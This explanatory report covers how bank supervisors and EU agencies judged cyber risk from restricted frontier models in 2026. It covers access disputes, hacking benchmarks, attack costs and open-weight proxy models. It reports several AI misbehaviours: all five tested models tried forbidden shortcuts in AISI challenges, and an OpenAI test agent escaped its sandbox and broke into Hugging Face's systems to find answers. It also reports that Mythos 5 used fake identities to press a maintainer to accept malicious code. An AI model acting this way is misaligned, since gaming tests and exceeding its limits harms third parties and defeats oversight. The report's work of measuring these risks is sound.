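# Overseeing the risks of AI models that the overseer cannot run

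## How supervisors came to face a model they could not test

Some AI models are dangerous enough that governments have to plan for them, but the officials responsible cannot always use them. An overseer, meaning any public body that must judge a risk from an AI model, may have to estimate how much harm a model could help someone do, tell firms how to prepare, and later judge whether they prepared well enough. Running the model at least lets the overseer test it. Without timely access, the overseer has to rely on other models, the developer's own reports, the findings of people who do have access, or the model itself some months later.

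Bank supervisors faced this problem in 2026. In April the American AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, and gave it only to organisations it chose. Several large American banks had it within days, but the Federal Reserve, which supervises many of them, was still asking for it in July. Most of the evidence on overseeing a model without being able to run it therefore concerns cyberattacks on banks, although the problem is not specific to finance.

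### Closed weights, open weights and restricted access

A model like this consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that training adjusts until the model performs well. A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time, so the models that qualify change as new ones appear.

The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the model's weights, the numbers that define it, private, and customers send it their requests. The developer can choose its customers, monitor what they ask, block some requests and shut down the service. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, run the model on their own machines and modify it, and nobody can recall it afterwards. The Brussels think tank CEPS (2026) concluded that making a foreign developer appoint a representative in the EU therefore achieves little once copies of the model are in circulation.

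An overseer can usually test a model with closed weights, because most such models are sold to anyone who opens an account, including a central bank. Mythos Preview was different because Anthropic declined to put it on general sale.

### What a bank supervisor does

A bank supervisor works to keep banks solvent and operating, and has legal powers to make them fix the problems it finds. In the euro area, the European Central Bank (ECB) supervises the largest banks directly, through a joint team of EU and national supervisors for each bank. Supervisors also oversee banks' technology, because a bank that cannot process payments is in trouble however much capital it holds.

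In June, Claudia Buch, chair of the ECB's Supervisory Board, replied to a question about advanced AI from a member of the European Parliament. Her reply listed the ways the ECB looks for weaknesses in banks' systems (Buch, 2026). Its staff inspect banks on site. In 2024 it ran a cyber resilience stress test, in which banks worked through how they would cope with a serious attack. It also draws on threat-led penetration tests, in which authorised testers attack a bank's live systems as a real intruder might, and it helps oversee the outside technology companies that banks depend on. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) provides the legal basis for much of this work.

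All these methods examine the bank but rely on assumptions about the attacker. Somebody decides how skilled the mock intruder should be, or how severe the imagined attack. That works reasonably well while attackers' abilities change slowly. A new model that finds flaws faster and more cheaply than before puts those assumptions in doubt, and inspecting the bank more closely will not correct them.

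Four roles recur in this story. The developer builds the model and decides who may use it. A tester runs the model to find out what it can do. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, was an early tester of Mythos, according to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*. A supervised firm, here usually a bank, has to defend itself. The overseer has to judge the model, the firm or both.

One organisation can hold several of these roles, which confuses arguments about access. JPMorgan Chase is a supervised firm that also runs the model on its own software. The Fed supervises banks, but it also operates payment systems that banks use to send each other money, and those systems are themselves targets. *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries* (Mueller, 2026) reports that the danger of an outage in them was part of what drew the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent,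 into the subject. So when the Fed asks for a model, it may be acting as a defender that wants to scan its own systems, or as an overseer that wants to learn what the banks are up against. A model good enough for one purpose is probably good enough for the other.

### April and May 2026

Anthropic announced the model and the scheme for sharing it on 7 April. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It found nearly all of them without human guidance. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine remotely. Another had gone undetected for 16 years in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times. Anthropic reported these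 flaws to the software's maintainers, who fixed them, so outsiders could check the examples. For many other flaws, it published only a cryptographic hash of the details, which lets it prove later that it knew about the flaw without revealing it now.

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to defenders first. Eleven organisations joined as launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and JPMorgan Chase, the only bank. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in credits for participants' use. Anthropic said it did not plan to release Mythos Preview generally and wanted better safeguards (the filters and other controls that limit misuse) before it offered models of this class widely.

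That same Tuesday, Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Fed, met the heads of the largest American banks at the Treasury. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI*, citing unnamed sources, reported that the meeting was meant to ensure the banks knew of the risks from Mythos and similar models and were taking precautions. The chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs attended, according to a Reuters report carried by RTÉ. The Fed did not have Mythos itself. Even so, the officials told the banks to use it to look for their own weaknesses, and by the following Monday Goldman Sachs, Citigroup, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley were testing it, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Insurance Journal's *Wall Street Banks Try Out Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

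Euro-area banks, by contrast, still had no access to Mythos on 8 May, a source told S&P Global. On 21 April Joachim Nagel, president of Germany's central bank and a member of the ECB's Governing Council, had said that all relevant institutions should have the technology. His argument, as quoted in Bloomberg's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026), was partly that a bank that can scan its systems with Mythos has a competitive advantage over one that cannot. That argument supports giving the model to banks but leaves open whether their supervisor needs it too.

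Public bodies received information about Mythos before they had access to it. In May, Anthropic agreed to brief finance ministries and central banks on the vulnerabilities that the model had found. McCann (2026), in *Anthropic to Brief Central Banks as Mythos Triggers Global Financial Security Concerns*, linked this to requests involving the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors threats to the financial system. At a briefing, a central bank can question the developer but cannot try anything on the model that the developer has not tried.

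Supervisors also began to act without access to the model. By the end of May, the ECB was pressing banks to fix their technology faster, while American regulators had set no formal expectations, according to *ECB tells banks to speed tech fixes as AI shrinks the clock* (Pape, 2026).

OpenAI, Anthropic's main American rival, has its own scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, which lets defenders it has vetted use its models for security work with fewer restrictions. It was also more open with Brussels, and that spring it offered the European Commission, the EU's executive, access to a new model. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reported the offer alongside Anthropic's refusal, in the same weeks, to appear before members of the European Parliament, which Anthropic attributed to short notice.

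### The June expansion and the export directive

At the start of June, access seemed about to widen. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, would join Project Glasswing. If ENISA was the first EU body to get access, then the ECB, which is also an EU body, did not yet have it. A day later Anthropic added about 150 organisations, bringing the total to roughly 200. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported that they came from fields such as power, healthcare and communications, and that Anthropic declined to name them. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* cites press reports that list more than 15 countries, including Germany, France, Italy, Spain, Belgium and the Netherlands. It is unclear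 whether any euro-area bank was among the new organisations.

ENISA had only been offered a place, and the terms were still unsettled. Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* reported that the two sides had to agree on secure access on the European side. According to heise online, citing the *Financial Times*, one sticking point was how far Anthropic would be able to see into EU systems when European bodies used the model. The developer sets the terms on which a closed-weight model runs, so an agency that uses one to search for vulnerabilities in public networks may reveal them to a foreign company.

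Then, in mid-June, the US government issued an export control directive barring foreign nationals from using two newer Anthropic models: Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, and Fable 5, a more restricted version that Anthropic had released broadly. Anthropic responded by switching both off worldwide, even for its own staff outside the United States, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, then let Anthropic restore Mythos to a group of "trusted partners", and on 30 June the government lifted the controls. For CEPS, the episode proved that Washington could suddenly end even the prospect of access, with no European say.

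Fable 5 was back by 1 July. Mythos 5 at first returned only to approved American organisations.

The difference between the two matters to anyone hoping to learn about Mythos from Fable 5, the version on general sale. Anthropic added safeguards to Fable 5 before restoring it. *Anthropic is restoring Fable 5, but questions linger* (Crosman, 2026) describes one that switches to another model, Opus 4.8, if a request triggers the security controls. From July, a supervisor with an ordinary account could therefore use Fable 5 but get answers from Opus 4.8 on the requests that bear on cyberattacks.

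### The Fed's request and ENISA's access

Kevin Warsh had succeeded Powell at the Fed by 15 July, when a senator asked him about Mythos at a hearing on monetary policy. "We are not the deciders as to who has access," Warsh replied, adding that the Fed had been asking for a range of new models, for itself and for other institutions, "so that they can protect themselves". The exchange drew little notice until the following week, when a CNBC report, *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026), pointed out that the Fed had gone at least three months without the model it had warned the banks about. Warsh gave protection as the reason for seeking the models, and nothing he said suggests that the Fed meant to measure Mythos in order to set rules for banks, though it might well have done so once it had access.

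The ECB meanwhile acted on the assumption that attackers would soon have such tools. On 7 July it asked every bank it directly supervises to submit an action plan by the end of October (MLex, *Big banks should submit AI cybersecurity action plan by Oct. 31*, 2026).

ENISA got Mythos 5 in September. The Commission confirmed on the 10th that the agency was testing it, five months after Anthropic's first announcement and more than three after the agreement in principle. OpenAI took only about a week to give ENISA access to GPT-6 Astra after releasing it on 3 September, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026) reports that the agency had earlier received another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6-Cyber. The difference between the two companies suggests that much of the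 delay with Mythos came from the negotiation over that model and the export directive, and that arranging secure access for a European agency need not take months.

ENISA may use Mythos 5 only for defence, and the model was no longer the newest when the agency received it. The Commission told Techzine that ENISA did not have Mythos 5.1. According to an unnamed insider, the UK's AI Security Institute did not have it either, despite its early start with the original.

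### Who has access in December 2026

On 6 October Anthropic folded Project Glasswing into a larger Cyber Verification Program with three levels of access. Security teams apply for the level that suits their work. Anthropic says that every level includes its most capable models, Mythos 5.1 among them, and that existing Glasswing members move to the level called Specialized Access. This makes a Mythos-class model something an organisation can apply for, where in April it had to wait for an invitation. The developer still decides. The position of the main public bodies is patchy, and parts of it are not public:

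- The Fed was without Mythos on 15 July. It declined to comment to CNBC a week later, and whether it has since got the model is not publicly known. In November Warsh had its staff drawing up contingency plans for a range of AI outcomes, attacks on critical infrastructure included, according to Pringle (2026), in *Kevin Warsh has Fed staff building Wall Street-style contingencies for AI outcomes*. Planning of that sort can go ahead either way.
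- Nothing public indicates that the ECB has any Mythos model. It has the banks' action plans, which it was assessing in November. In the ECB's *Written overview for the exchange of views* (2026) with euro-area finance ministers, it put the supervisor's part as "raising awareness, setting expectations and sharing information". Whether a supervisor can do that well without the model is a matter of dispute.
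- ENISA has Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra. If it counts as a Glasswing member, the October change should have brought it Mythos 5.1 as well, but that is an inference from the programme's terms. ENISA has no supervisory powers over banks, so what it learns helps the ECB only if it passes the findings on.
- The EU AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the EU's AI Act on general-purpose models, has had enforcement powers since 2 August and began with a team of 36. The Commission's September announcement concerned ENISA. It is not publicly known whether the AI Office has used Mythos itself.

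### Two questions for the supervisor

If the ECB obtained Mythos, it could run the model against practice networks and learn a good deal about how strong an attacker with such a model would be. It would learn much less about any particular bank, because an attack's success also depends on things a supervisor finds out at the bank: how many old servers are left unpatched, how quickly staff notice an intruder, and whether the bank can restore its systems from backups.

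The ECB's latest annual review found deficiencies at 92% of lenders, and nearly three-quarters received poor scores, according to Walker (2026), in *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks*. Supervisors can find weaknesses on that scale without a frontier model, and attackers may not need one to exploit some of them. But a supervisor cannot tell from a list of weaknesses which ones are urgent. A flaw that only a handful of experts could exploit last year can reasonably wait for the next upgrade, unless a model will now find it in an afternoon.

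For each bank, a supervisor therefore has to judge how strong the attacker is and whether the bank's defences will hold. Lack of access to the model mainly makes the first judgement harder. It also affects the second, because every test of a defence relies on a guess about the attacker.

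## What tests of cyber ability measure and what they leave out

A supervisor that cannot run Mythos Preview has to estimate the model's cyber ability from tests that other people ran. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published many of these tests, and a group of academics working with staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google produced another. The scores depend heavily on the test conditions, so a supervisor needs to know those too.

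### Isolated hacking challenges

In a capture-the-flag challenge, testers hide a short string of text, the flag, in a vulnerable system, and the model has to exploit the weakness to retrieve it. Each challenge tests a particular skill, such as attacking a website or working out what a program does without its source code. AISI has 95 of these challenges at four levels of difficulty, according to *A Mythos moment?* (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), whose members are central banks.

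No model could complete the expert-level tasks before April 2025. A year later, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. Each attempt could use up to 50 million tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. Aldasoro and colleagues, also using AISI figures, give 68.6% for Mythos Preview and 71.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The two figures for Mythos Preview differ by more than the 2.8 points between the two models, so these scores are a poor basis for ranking them.

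The suite has also become too easy to measure the full ability of Mythos Preview. To compare models over time, AISI runs the suite with a simple agent and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May that Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks every time, even under that limit. AISI estimates that each of those tasks would take a human expert at least eight hours.

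### Cyber ranges

An intruder has to chain many skills together and recover when a step fails. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk from February 2025, explains that the institute turned to cyber ranges because of the limits of isolated challenges. A cyber range is a simulated network that a model must attack from start to finish.

AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, imitates a small company's network. The model starts with access to the network and has to steal data from a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes an attack of 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones, in which the model surveys the network, steals credentials and moves from machine to machine. The harness, the software that gives the model tools and memory, is a standard agent with common security-testing tools. It condenses the record of the model's earlier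 work when that record grows too long.

AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish the range. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, averaged 16 steps. GPT-5.5 later also finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts.

The second range, Cooling Tower, simulates a power plant. The model must get from the office network into the industrial equipment and disrupt the cooling system. *When machines attack* (Crisanto, Currat and Yong, 2026), a BIS paper for financial supervisors, explains that the range has only seven steps but that each is a much larger piece of work. Mythos Preview failed to finish it in April, but a newer version finished it in 3 of 10 attempts in May.

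### ExploitGym

Finding a flaw in a program is only part of an attack, because many flaws just crash the program or can't be exploited. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) measured whether models can turn a known flaw into a working attack. It used 898 real vulnerabilities: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in the JavaScript engine that Google's Chrome browser uses, and 193 in the core of the Linux operating system.

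For each flaw, the agent gets the source code, a description and an input that triggers the problem. It must then run code on the target with privileges it should not have, and retrieve a flag to prove it. In the main experiment, each model had one attempt of up to two hours per flaw, and the standard defences that make such attacks harder were off. The researchers then repeated the successful tasks with those defences on.

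| Model | Exploited the given flaw | Got the flag by any route | Exploited the given flaw despite standard defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 226 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 210 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 65 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 36 | 0 |

The headline scores, in the first column, are 17% of the vulnerabilities for Mythos Preview and 13% for GPT-5.5. They exclude cases where the model got in through some other flaw. Wang and colleagues had good reasons to exclude these cases, since they wanted to compare models on the same flaws, and a model may already know about holes in old software. But an attacker would not care which flaw worked, and if any route counts, Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 shrinks from 37 to 16.

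With standard defences on, Mythos Preview still exploited 45 flaws, about 5% of the whole set. This is probably the more useful figure for a supervisor, because most real machines have those defences. Which model does better also depends on the target. On the Linux flaws, which the researchers consider the strongest sign of advanced ability, GPT-5.5 exploited 22 without the defences and Mythos Preview exploited 12.

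### How elicitation changes a score

Elicitation means getting a model's best performance out of it, and the result depends heavily on how much time or computing the model gets. When Wang and colleagues extended ExploitGym's time limit from two hours to six, Opus 4.6 stopped making progress after about half an hour, at roughly 15 exploits, while Mythos Preview was still adding new ones well past the second hour. The two-hour limit had therefore understated the stronger model's score more than the weaker one's. AISI also found that Mythos Preview's results on The Last Ones were still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt.

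Test results also depend on the instructions a model receives. In ExploitGym, the researchers obtained Mythos Preview's results in collaboration with Anthropic, and the model received an extra file of guidance, which may explain some of its lead. Claude Opus 4.7 exploited only 7 flaws, while the older Opus 4.6 exploited 15, largely because Opus 4.7 often decided early that a flaw was unusable and gave up. A prompt telling it to persist might have changed the result considerably. GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks on safety grounds.

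The experiments also ran without the developers' filters against misuse. When the researchers turned OpenAI's default filters back on, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards any exploit under ordinary prompting. The main scores therefore measure what someone could do with the model if those filters were missing or had failed. It is reasonable for a supervisor to plan for that case, but ordinary customers don't get the model in that state.

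### What an attack costs

Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that a full attack uses about 100 million tokens. At July 2026 prices, that would cost $5,000 to $10,000 with Mythos Preview, about a fifth as much with other frontier models such as Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, and as little as $50 to $100 with cheaper models such as DeepSeek.

AISI actually paid about $85 for a range run of 100 million tokens with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. The BIS estimate implies $1,000 to $2,000 for a model in the Opus line, more than ten times what AISI paid. One likely reason is that an agent rereads its earlier work at every step, and developers charge far less for text that the model has recently processed. If Mythos Preview does cost five times as much as Opus, a run would cost about $425.

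Both estimates are for a single attempt, whether or not it succeeds. At Mythos Preview's April success rate of 3 in 10, an attacker would need a little over three attempts on average for each success, which would cost about $17,000 to $33,000 on the BIS figures, or $1,400 on the lower estimate. The low price for DeepSeek is likewise for 100 million tokens from a weaker model, not for a successful break-in.

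Neither estimate would do much to deter a single attack on a bank. The difference between them matters more if the attacker wants to try hundreds of targets.

### Why success counts for more than failure

If a model takes over a simulated network, it can take over that network under those conditions. If it fails, the cause could be a lack of skill, but it could also be a bad prompt, a poor harness, a refusal or too small a budget. Test results are therefore a lower bound on what the model can do.

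In April, for example, Mythos Preview failed the Cooling Tower range because it got stuck in the ordinary IT part and never reached the industrial part. AISI warned at the time against taking this failure as evidence that the model was weak at attacking industrial systems.

Successes also need checking, because a model may have captured a flag only by finding a flaw in the test. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that AISI looked for cheating by five models from OpenAI and Anthropic in hacking challenges and found that all five had tried shortcuts or actions that the rules prohibited.

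In ExploitGym, AI judges decided whether each exploit had used the intended flaw. Human experts checked 58 cases. One judge, running on GPT-5.5, agreed with the experts every time. The other, running on Claude Opus 4.6, made two mistakes, both times accepting an exploit that had used an unrelated flaw. Only the Claude judge assessed Mythos Preview's exploits, so Mythos Preview's score of 157 may be a few too high. The count of 226 flags does not depend on the judge.

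The lower bound also applies only to the kind of target tested. An unusually easy network makes a model look more dangerous to real companies than it is, while weak elicitation makes it look less capable. A supervisor cannot assume that these errors cancel out, because nobody has measured either one.

### How much ten runs can show

AISI ran The Last Ones only ten times with each leading model, so luck plays a large part in the results. Suppose that Mythos Preview has a fixed probability *p* of finishing in any one run, and that the runs are independent. The chance of exactly *k* successes in ten runs is

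C(10, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(10 − *k*),

where C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* runs succeed. Adding this up for *k* = 3 to 10 gives the chance of three or more successes, and it falls to 2.5% when *p* is about 7%. The chance of three or fewer successes falls to 2.5% when *p* is about 65%. Three successes in ten therefore give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7% to 65%. The same method gives these intervals for other results:

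| Successful runs | 95% interval for the true success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
| 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |

A model that fails ten times in a row could still have a true success rate of nearly a third. The newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, and the confidence interval for its success rate overlaps widely with the original's. If the two versions were equally good, a gap of at least three successes would turn up about 37% of the time, by Fisher's exact test. The newer version also finished Cooling Tower, so the improvement may well be real, but ten runs on The Last Ones are not enough to establish it. AISI reports the average number of steps completed too, which helps because it uses information from the failed runs.

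The exact success rate matters less when an attacker can keep trying. Ten independent attempts give a 97% chance of at least one success if each has a 30% chance, and about a 50% chance if each has a 7% chance. But on a real network, a failed attempt may alert the defenders, making the next one harder.

These intervals cover only chance variation between runs on one simulated network. Repeating The Last Ones a thousand times would give a very precise success rate for that network, but a bank's network might be much easier or harder.

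### Ranges with better defences

The Last Ones and Cooling Tower had no defenders or defensive software, and the model was not penalised for actions that would have set off an alarm. Crisanto and colleagues point out that they also had fewer machines, users and files than a real company. AISI concluded in April that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against good defences. It said it would build ranges with active monitoring and real-time response, but in July it still described its ranges as lacking active defenders and penalties for alerts.

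On 1 December AISI published results from a much harder range, Zero Energy, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The range imitates a company that does sensitive research. AISI did not plant a route for the model to find, as it had in The Last Ones. It built the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. According to Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the network has separate corporate, management and research sections, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and software on its machines that looks for malicious activity.

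GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's newest model in the test, took control of the research section in all 12 attempts. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, did so in all 11 completed attempts, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, as saying the institute had expected the range to hold for much longer.

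This is strong evidence that hardening a network is no longer enough to stop the best models. But several features made the test easier than AISI intended or than attacking a real company would be. A configuration error let the models reach protected internal services from the start. AISI had also turned off some Windows protections that did not work well in the simulation. The network had automated defences but no security team, human or AI, to respond to an alarm. Fifteen hours of experiments would give a bank's security staff many chances to notice something, but the test did not measure whether they would.

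AISI regards even these results as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), and GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different prompts. In another project, AISI spent two weeks using frontier models to look for weaknesses in a copy of its own cloud platform with live-style defences. They found a misconfiguration that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. The aim was to fix the platform, though, so the exercise produced no success rate for attacks.

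Other tests gave similar results. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, an outside evaluator, compared that model with GPT-5.6 Sol at finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. On challenges Irregular rated hard, the success rate rose from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% for GPT-6 Astra, although neither model solved any in the top category, Elite. In separate multi-step attack scenarios, the average success rate rose from 27% to 59%. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that GPT-6 Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, a different benchmark from ExploitGym.

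Less evidence is available on the Mythos models. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared Mythos 5 with a Chinese open-weight model on three new ranges with stronger security, and found that the two models performed about equally. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range. The newer Mythos 5.1 may do better.

In all these tests the model works alone, but many real attackers would use it as an assistant. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a trial that AISI commissioned to measure that kind of help. In the trial, 157 people attempted hacking challenges, half with AI tools and half without. The trial ended in January 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so it cannot show how much that model would help a human attacker.

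### From test networks to real companies

An OpenAI test that went wrong in July 2026 bears directly on whether these scores carry over to real systems. The internal test was based on ExploitGym, and OpenAI ran it with safeguards off on an agent that used GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model. Crisanto and colleagues recount that the agent looked for the solutions instead of solving the tasks. It broke out of its test environment through a previously unknown flaw, reached the internet and guessed that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, might have the answers. It then got into the company's live systems and ran unauthorised code there. Hugging Face reported limited access to internal data and credentials, and no changes to its public pages.

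The BIS paper calls this "preliminary evidence" that abilities seen in controlled tests can carry over to real systems. That seems right, and perhaps a little cautious, because the agent did break into a real company. Like a success on a cyber range, the incident sets a lower bound on the agent's ability. It does not give a success rate, because there is no count of comparable attempts that failed. OpenAI had also removed the safeguards and given the agent a lot of computing power, so an ordinary customer could not have expected the same result.

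GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt on the Zero Energy range, yet it was part of the agent that broke into Hugging Face. The agent also used a stronger model, which may have done most of the work, but a bank would still be unwise to conclude from the Zero Energy result that it is safe from an attacker with GPT-5.6 Sol.

A second incident that month had a different outcome. During AISI's own tests, agents with internet access took unauthorised action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions listed in AISI's *Incident Report*. In the most serious case, the agent used fake identities to pressure the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code, which the maintainer recognised and refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases it was narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being alert. AISI's ranges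 lack the security staff and wary users who helped prevent harm here.

AISI has since tightened its controls on internet access, and the Zero Energy tests ran with no internet access at all. That makes testing safer, but a real attacker could use the internet to look things up or download tools. Some future scores may therefore understate what an attacker could do with the same model.

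## Testing open-weight models as stand-ins

Most published scores for Mythos Preview come from people Anthropic gave access to. An overseer without access can download an open-weight model and run similar tests on it. A model tested in place of one the overseer cannot run is called a proxy model.

Attackers can download the proxy too, so anything it can do in a test is already available to them. For example, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3, a model the Chinese company Z.ai released in August, worked out how to attack Firefox users by studying security fixes that the browser's makers had published but not yet sent to users. This took about $1,000 of computing. A bank cannot install an update that has not been released, so this result is worth knowing whatever Mythos can do.

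Estimating the ability of the hidden model from the proxy's results is much less certain.

### From a proxy's score to an estimate

The overseer must first choose a proxy, and the choice goes out of date quickly. GLM-5.2 was the best open-weight model at cyberattacks in June 2026, Kimi K3 overtook it in July, and GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro followed by early November.

Next, the overseer has to elicit the proxy's best performance. Open weights help because the overseer can train away refusals, and if it uses its own machines, no developer sees its prompts. But the best open-weight models are very large. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes a model in the three-trillion-parameter class. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone take up about three terabytes of memory, so the overseer needs a rack of specialised chips or a hosting company.

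The proxy then takes the tests that outsiders have already run on the hidden model, ideally with the same harness and token limit.

Finally, the overseer adjusts the score for the distance between the two models. AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), rates models on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). If the proxy solves a fraction *p* of the tasks and the hidden model is *D* points ahead, the hidden model's odds of success should be

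*p* / (1 − *p*) × 10^(*D*/400).

A proxy that solves 20% of the tasks has odds of 0.25. A hidden model 400 points ahead would have odds of 2.5, or a success rate of 71%.

The overseer can guess *D* without testing the hidden model by multiplying the points that leading models usually gain in a month by the capability lag, which is the number of months that the proxy is behind. This assumes that the hidden model is on the trend and that its lead is the same on every kind of task. Neither assumption held up well in 2026.

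### AISI's July 2026 study

The main public estimate of the lag for cyberattacks is AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026. AISI tested two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Each model had five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Eighteen of the tasks suit a technical person with little security experience, 25 suit someone with one to three years, 19 need three to ten years, and 8 need more than ten. AISI also ran each model ten times on The Last Ones, the simulated company network with a 32-step attack.

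To get a lag, AISI looked for closed models with similar results and counted the months between the release dates.

| Model | Short tasks | The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, 4 months older | Level with Opus 4.5, just under 7 months older |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Level with Opus 4.5, 5 months older | Worse than Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older |

AISI concluded that open-weight models trailed the frontier by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months in its internal tests of models released between January and September 2025. The 4-to-7-month range fits GLM-5.2 well, but not DeepSeek's result on The Last Ones, because Sonnet 4.5 was not a frontier model at cyberattacks even when it was new. A run on The Last Ones cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and far less with DeepSeek, but a supervisor that used DeepSeek as a proxy would have to allow for a longer lag.

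AISI gave every model the same number of tokens, but an attacker is more likely to have a fixed amount of money. On tasks that Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek both solved every time, Opus cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek cost $0.28. An attacker could make more than 40 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus. The lag is therefore smaller in practice than it appears on tasks where repeated attempts help.

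AISI considered the range results weaker evidence than the short-task results because it has fewer ranges. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, and AISI could not tell whether it lacked a hacking skill or lost track of a long task. A better harness might fix the second problem. AISI did no special elicitation for the open-weight models and thought it had probably slightly underestimated them.

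AISI cautioned that its results did not predict whether open-weight models would match the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. GLM-5.2 had only caught up with models from November to February, before those jumps, so AISI could not measure how long open-weight models take to match one.

GLM-5.2 reached step 11 of The Last Ones on average, while Mythos Preview had averaged step 22 and sometimes finished. A supervisor who used GLM-5.2 as a stand-in without adjusting the result would have expected an attacker to get only a third of the way into a network.

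Part of the reason is that small differences in reliability compound over a long attack. Suppose each of the 32 steps succeeds independently with probability *q*. The whole attack then succeeds with probability *q*^32, which is about 3% if *q* is 0.90, 19% if it is 0.95 and 38% if it is 0.97. Real runs don't work quite like this, since models tend to get stuck at particular steps. Still, a proxy that never finishes an attack may be only a little less reliable at each step than a hidden model that finishes often.

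### How long open-weight models took to catch up

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July, and AISI and CAISI published joint tests of it a week later. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, and finished in one of ten attempts.

Even on this one range, the lag depends on the measure used. Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones about three months after Mythos Preview first did. Measured by average steps, the lag is about five months, because Kimi K3's average of 17 is close to the 16 for Opus 4.6, which came out in February.

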